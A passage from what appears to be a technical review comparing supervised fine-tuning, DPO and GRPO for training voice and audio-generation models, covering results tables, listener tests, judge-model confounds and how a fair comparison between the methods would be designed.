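| Adaptive weight, GRPO on text tokens, no smoothing | 53.2 | 2.53 |
| Adaptive weight, GRPO on text tokens, smoothed | 55.2 | 2.92 |

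Restricting GRPO to text tokens clearly helped, since both mixtures that applied it to all tokens scored below the original model. But an equal mixture with text-only GRPO was hardly better than the original model, so most of the gain came from the changing weight.

That weight began at 0.1 to 0.2 and settled between 0.35 and 0.55. Because of the smoothing, a single group of replies hardly affects it, so it works much like a schedule that starts with SFT and adds more GRPO later. A preset schedule with the same shape might do as well without using the rewards to calculate the weight, but Chen and colleagues didn't test one.

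The final weights also imply surprisingly uneven rewards. Even with the sigmoid at its maximum, a weight of 0.35 requires an average variance of 1.75. For comparison, two replies scoring 2 and two scoring 5 have a variance of 2.25. When people rated the original model's answers to the same prompt, the variance for meaning was only 1.07. Either training made the replies more varied or the reward model exaggerated the differences between them.

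The method was sensitive to the smoothing. When the previous weight counted for 99% instead of 90%, the reasoning score fell from 55.2 to 51.0, and at 50% it was 54.8. Using groups of eight replies instead of four raised the reasoning score to 57.2 but didn't improve the voice. Chen and colleagues give one score for each setting and no measure of variation between runs, so differences of two or three points between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

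#### Listeners' judgements

People compared the hybrid version of VITA-Audio with the original without knowing which was which. Three raters judged each item, and the majority decided.

| Question | Hybrid better | Tie | Original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.8% | 16.2% | 20.0% |
| Naturalness | 66.2% | 13.8% | 20.0% |
| Overall | 68.8% | 13.7% | 17.5% |

The main text of *WavAlign* gives 80 items and the appendix 40, but the percentages are only possible with 80. The listeners clearly preferred the trained model, but they never heard the versions trained with SFT, DPO or GRPO alone, so their judgements can't show that the hybrid is better than any of these. The ranking of the methods comes from automatic judges, and on VStyle the judge also supplied the rewards for GRPO and the hybrid. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a better judge of audio could change their diagnosis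 and their results.

### Controls from other audio tasks

DPO usually follows SFT, so a model with DPO has also had more training. Some of its improvement might come from the extra steps or from seeing better examples, rather than from the rejected replies. Guo and colleagues checked this for transcription with a second round of SFT, which didn't reduce errors the way DPO did. Two studies of audio generation have similar controls, but neither involves dialogue, and both use models that gradually turn noise into sound instead of choosing one token after another.

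#### More SFT steps

*EmpDPO* trained a speech synthesiser to stress the words that a user marks in the text. It first ran SFT on 711 hours of recorded speech, with marks on the words that an automatic detector classified as stressed. It then sampled recordings from this model, used the same detector to pair strong emphasis with weak emphasis, and ran 10,000 steps of DPO. As a control, it continued SFT for 10,000 steps instead.

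This kind of model has no simple log-probability for a recording, so the DPO loss compares how accurately the model removes noise from the chosen and rejected recordings. The developers also added a replay term, the ordinary SFT loss on other recordings. They tried replaying either the real speech from SFT or the chosen samples from the preference pairs.

| Version | Gain in emphasis | Loudness | Predicted quality (NISQA) |
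|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.069 | −19.7 | 4.42 |
| SFT, 10,000 more steps | 0.069 | −19.7 | 4.41 |
| DPO, chosen samples replayed | 0.136 | −14.0 | 3.74 |
| DPO, real speech replayed | 0.136 | −19.6 | 4.34 |

Additional SFT left the emphasis unchanged, while DPO almost doubled it. The detector that measured the gain had also labelled the preference pairs, but a listening test confirmed the improvement. On a scale from 1 to 5, 364 native speakers of six languages rated the emphasis at 3.15 after SFT and 3.56 after DPO with real speech. Naturalness barely changed, scoring 3.52 after SFT and 3.47 after DPO.

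The side effects depended heavily on the replay data. With the chosen samples as replay data, speech became 5.7 decibels louder than after SFT and predicted quality fell sharply. A developer who checked only emphasis and UTMOS, which was 3.59, would have missed these problems.

Without replay, the model could no longer produce intelligible speech. Its errors rose on both chosen and rejected recordings after about 2,000 steps. The developers suspect that the loss controlled only the difference between the two errors and let both grow. This fits the suggestion that all-token DPO on VITA-Audio did poorly because nothing kept the speech stable. Repeating that experiment with an SFT term on the speech tokens would test that suggestion.

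The control in *EmpDPO* rules out extra training steps as the explanation for DPO's gains, but better training examples could still explain them. The additional SFT used the original speech, while DPO used samples selected for strong emphasis.

#### SFT on the chosen examples

Kuan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following*, made the missing comparison for sound effects. Their model, TangoFlux, generated several clips for each request, such as one for rain, then footsteps, then a door opening. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B checked whether every sound was present and whether the order was right. Chosen clips had to pass both checks, while rejected clips failed at least one.

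DPO used the pairs of chosen and rejected clips. SFT started from the same model but used only the chosen clips. The table shows the percentage of new clips with every sound present and in order.

| Request | Original | SFT on chosen clips | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions of real recordings | 67.1 | 67.1 | 71.0 |
| Two sounds | 72.0 | 78.9 | 85.5 |
| Three sounds | 32.8 | 37.1 | 55.0 |
| Four sounds | 7.6 | 10.1 | 18.4 |
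| Short stories | 35.3 | 43.2 | 49.9 |

DPO did better than SFT on every kind of request, so the rejected clips added something that the chosen clips alone couldn't provide. The gap was widest for requests with three sounds. Missing sounds explain most of the gap, since SFT ordered the sounds in the stories about as well as DPO when all of them were present. SFT also moved the audio further from real recordings. On the captions, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real audio rose from 19.9 to 26.5 after SFT, but only to 20.1 after DPO.

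The judge for these tests, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, belongs to the same family as the judge that chose the pairs. Using a different size reduces the risk of rewarding one judge's biases but may not remove it. People agreed with the larger judge on about 90% of questions about whether a sound was present. In a small listening test, three people rated how well the clips matched their descriptions, and DPO raised the average from 3.39 to 4.28 out of 5. The listening test didn't include the SFT version.

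#### When fixed pairs go stale

Kuan and colleagues then repeated DPO for five rounds. In one version, the newly trained model generated new clips before each round, and the judge built new pairs from them. In the other, every round reused the first round's pairs.

The model kept improving with new pairs and levelled off after three or four rounds, but with fixed pairs it got worse at following requests and in sound quality after the second round. This is probably because the fixed pairs showed mistakes the model no longer made and none of its new ones.

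Sampling new replies halfway through training would also have revealed that Wu and colleagues' preference pairs were making Moshi more talkative. This brings DPO's workload closer to GRPO's, since the developer has to generate and judge replies again, but DPO needs only a few rounds of sampling instead of one at every step.

### Where DPO sits in open voice models

Technical reports describe which methods developers chose, but seldom what each stage contributed. All the voice models below begin with pre-training, and most then have a large SFT stage, but their later training differs.

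Training for Kimi-Audio's chat model ended with SFT. The *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) describes SFT on about 300,000 hours of data and no DPO. Kimi-Audio's developers used reinforcement learning only for Kimi-TTS, the synthesiser that produced speech for the training conversations. The Tongyi Fun Team added DPO on four goals after SFT for Fun-Audio-Chat. The *Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report* presents this stage as a difference from earlier models that relied mainly on SFT.

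StepFun, another Chinese company, has changed its approach several times. For the model in *Step-Audio-AQAA*, it ran two rounds of SFT and started DPO from the model after the first, because the second had improved some skills, such as singing, at the expense of others. It then averaged the parameters of all three models:

$$W = \frac{5\,W_{\text{SFT1}} + 5\,W_{\text{SFT2}} + W_{\text{DPO}}}{11}$$

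The DPO model is the first SFT model plus a change, so the final model keeps only one eleventh of that change. StepFun doesn't report how the model performed without the DPO change. Guo and colleagues also scaled down the change from DPO, and got their best transcription results when they kept a quarter of it.

Later models from StepFun use reinforcement learning. The *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes it as a way to improve the model's understanding of speech and other audio. The *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that rewarding a model only for correct answers makes it terse and emotionally flat. StepFun therefore trained a reward model that compares each reply with a reference reply. The comparison uses a written list of requirements if the request has one, and a general preference otherwise.

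These two kinds of judgement conflicted. When StepFun trained the model on them in separate stages, the later stage undid some of what the model had learned in the earlier one, so StepFun combined the stages. This supports joint training, although the report gives no figures for it. Step-Audio-R1.5 scored 41.2 on a test of long spoken conversations, up from 24.6 for the previous model. But it outputs text, and all eight tests score text, so the results don't measure its tone of voice.

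The *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar reason for using more than checkable rewards in live conversation: naturalness and emotional fit have no single correct answer.

StepAudio 3 Gen is the clearest exception to the advice from *WavAlign* to keep preferences away from speech tokens. After SFT, its developers applied GRPO to all 16 audio tokens in every frame. One model describes the generated sound, another scores from 0 to 100 how well the description matches the request, and a speech recogniser checks the words. With $s$ for the average matching score and $e$ for the error rate, the reward for speech is

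$$R = \frac{s}{100}\,e^{-3e} \quad \text{if } e \le 0.5, \text{ and otherwise } 0$$

where the $e$ at the base of the power is the usual constant, 2.718. A score of 80 with 10% of the words wrong gives a reward of 0.59. Multiplying the two parts prevents a model from making up for garbled words with the right style. The developers sampled 16 outputs per request and discarded groups with nearly equal rewards, which also avoids training on differences the judge can't measure. A generator has an easier task than a dialogue model here, because it doesn't have to decide what to say, and its reward is mostly about the sound.

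The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes DPO only for the Talker, in the third of its four training stages, alongside an online method called GSPO with rule-based rewards. The fourth stage lightly fine-tunes the Talker on the target voice. The Qwen Team first trained the Thinker to answer spoken questions as well as it answers the same questions in writing, then used reinforcement learning to correct faults in long conversations, such as switching languages, changing personality or forgetting instructions. The team therefore relied mainly on methods other than DPO to improve robustness and instruction-following.

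Li and colleagues also train the voice last. After reinforcement learning on timing, they freeze the rest of their full-duplex model and run SFT on the speech module alone. Both recipes let the developer repair the sound after preference training.

*GEPARD* (2026), which describes a speech synthesiser for live dialogue, shows why DPO remains useful. It reports that SFT couldn't penalise speech that ran on after the text had ended, because the training data had no examples of that mistake. The model sometimes stopped correctly, so its developers could pair good attempts with bad ones for DPO. Their DPO loss includes the model's decision at each frame whether to stop, and averages over frames so that a long recording doesn't count for more than a short one.

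The *AuK Technical Report* (2026) describes two training methods, chosen according to whether software could judge the output. No single automatic measure captured whether an edit to a recording was natural and went far enough, so people rated 20 versions of each edited recording, and the developers trained the model on those preferences with a DPO-style loss. For ordinary speech generation, where software can check the words and the speaker's identity, they used reinforcement learning. A similar division could suit dialogue, with DPO for tact or tone and online rewards for keeping to a sentence limit or replying on time.

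### What a fair comparison must equalise

A fair comparison would train SFT and DPO on the same prompts and, if possible, the same good replies. *WavAlign* instead used answers from existing and specially built datasets for SFT, and VITA-Audio's own attempts for DPO. If some dataset answers were worse than the model's own, SFT would look weak for that reason alone. The simplest remedy is to run SFT on the chosen reply in every pair, as Kuan and colleagues did. The training data for both methods should also cover the same goals, which it didn't on ParaIntent because the DPO pairs compared only the voice.

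**Updates and judged replies.** Giving each method the same number of updates, as *EmpDPO* does, rules out longer training as an explanation for different results, but the methods may still need different amounts of compute. For the 13,510 requests in *WavAlign*, sampling eight replies per request for DPO means generating and judging 108,080 replies, while one pass of GRPO with groups of four needs 54,040. DPO can reuse its replies in a second pass, whereas GRPO has to generate new ones. A study should therefore report both the number of updates and the number of judged replies.

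Each method also needs its own settings. Some runs by Wu and colleagues peaked less than a third of the way through the data, so a fixed number of steps can train DPO past its peak and lower its score. Choosing the best checkpoint on separate validation requests would avoid that, provided every method gets the same number of attempts.

**Starting model.** All versions should begin from the same checkpoint, ideally one that has already had SFT, since most developers apply DPO after SFT. Chen and colleagues tested SFT followed by GRPO but not SFT followed by DPO. Comparing finished products is even less informative. The synthesiser in *EmpDPO* scored slightly higher on emphasis (0.136 to 0.129) than Fish Audio S2, which was trained with SFT and then GRPO, but the two systems have different base models and training data, so the result can't show which algorithm is better.

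The methods that need labels should share one judge during training, and a different judge should score the results. Using the same judge for both on VStyle could have favoured GRPO and the hybrid over SFT, which was not trained on the judge's scores. Human listeners should then compare the trained versions with one another. *WavAlign* collected 240 listener judgements per question, which would be enough for a small first test if split among SFT, text-only DPO, GRPO and the hybrid.
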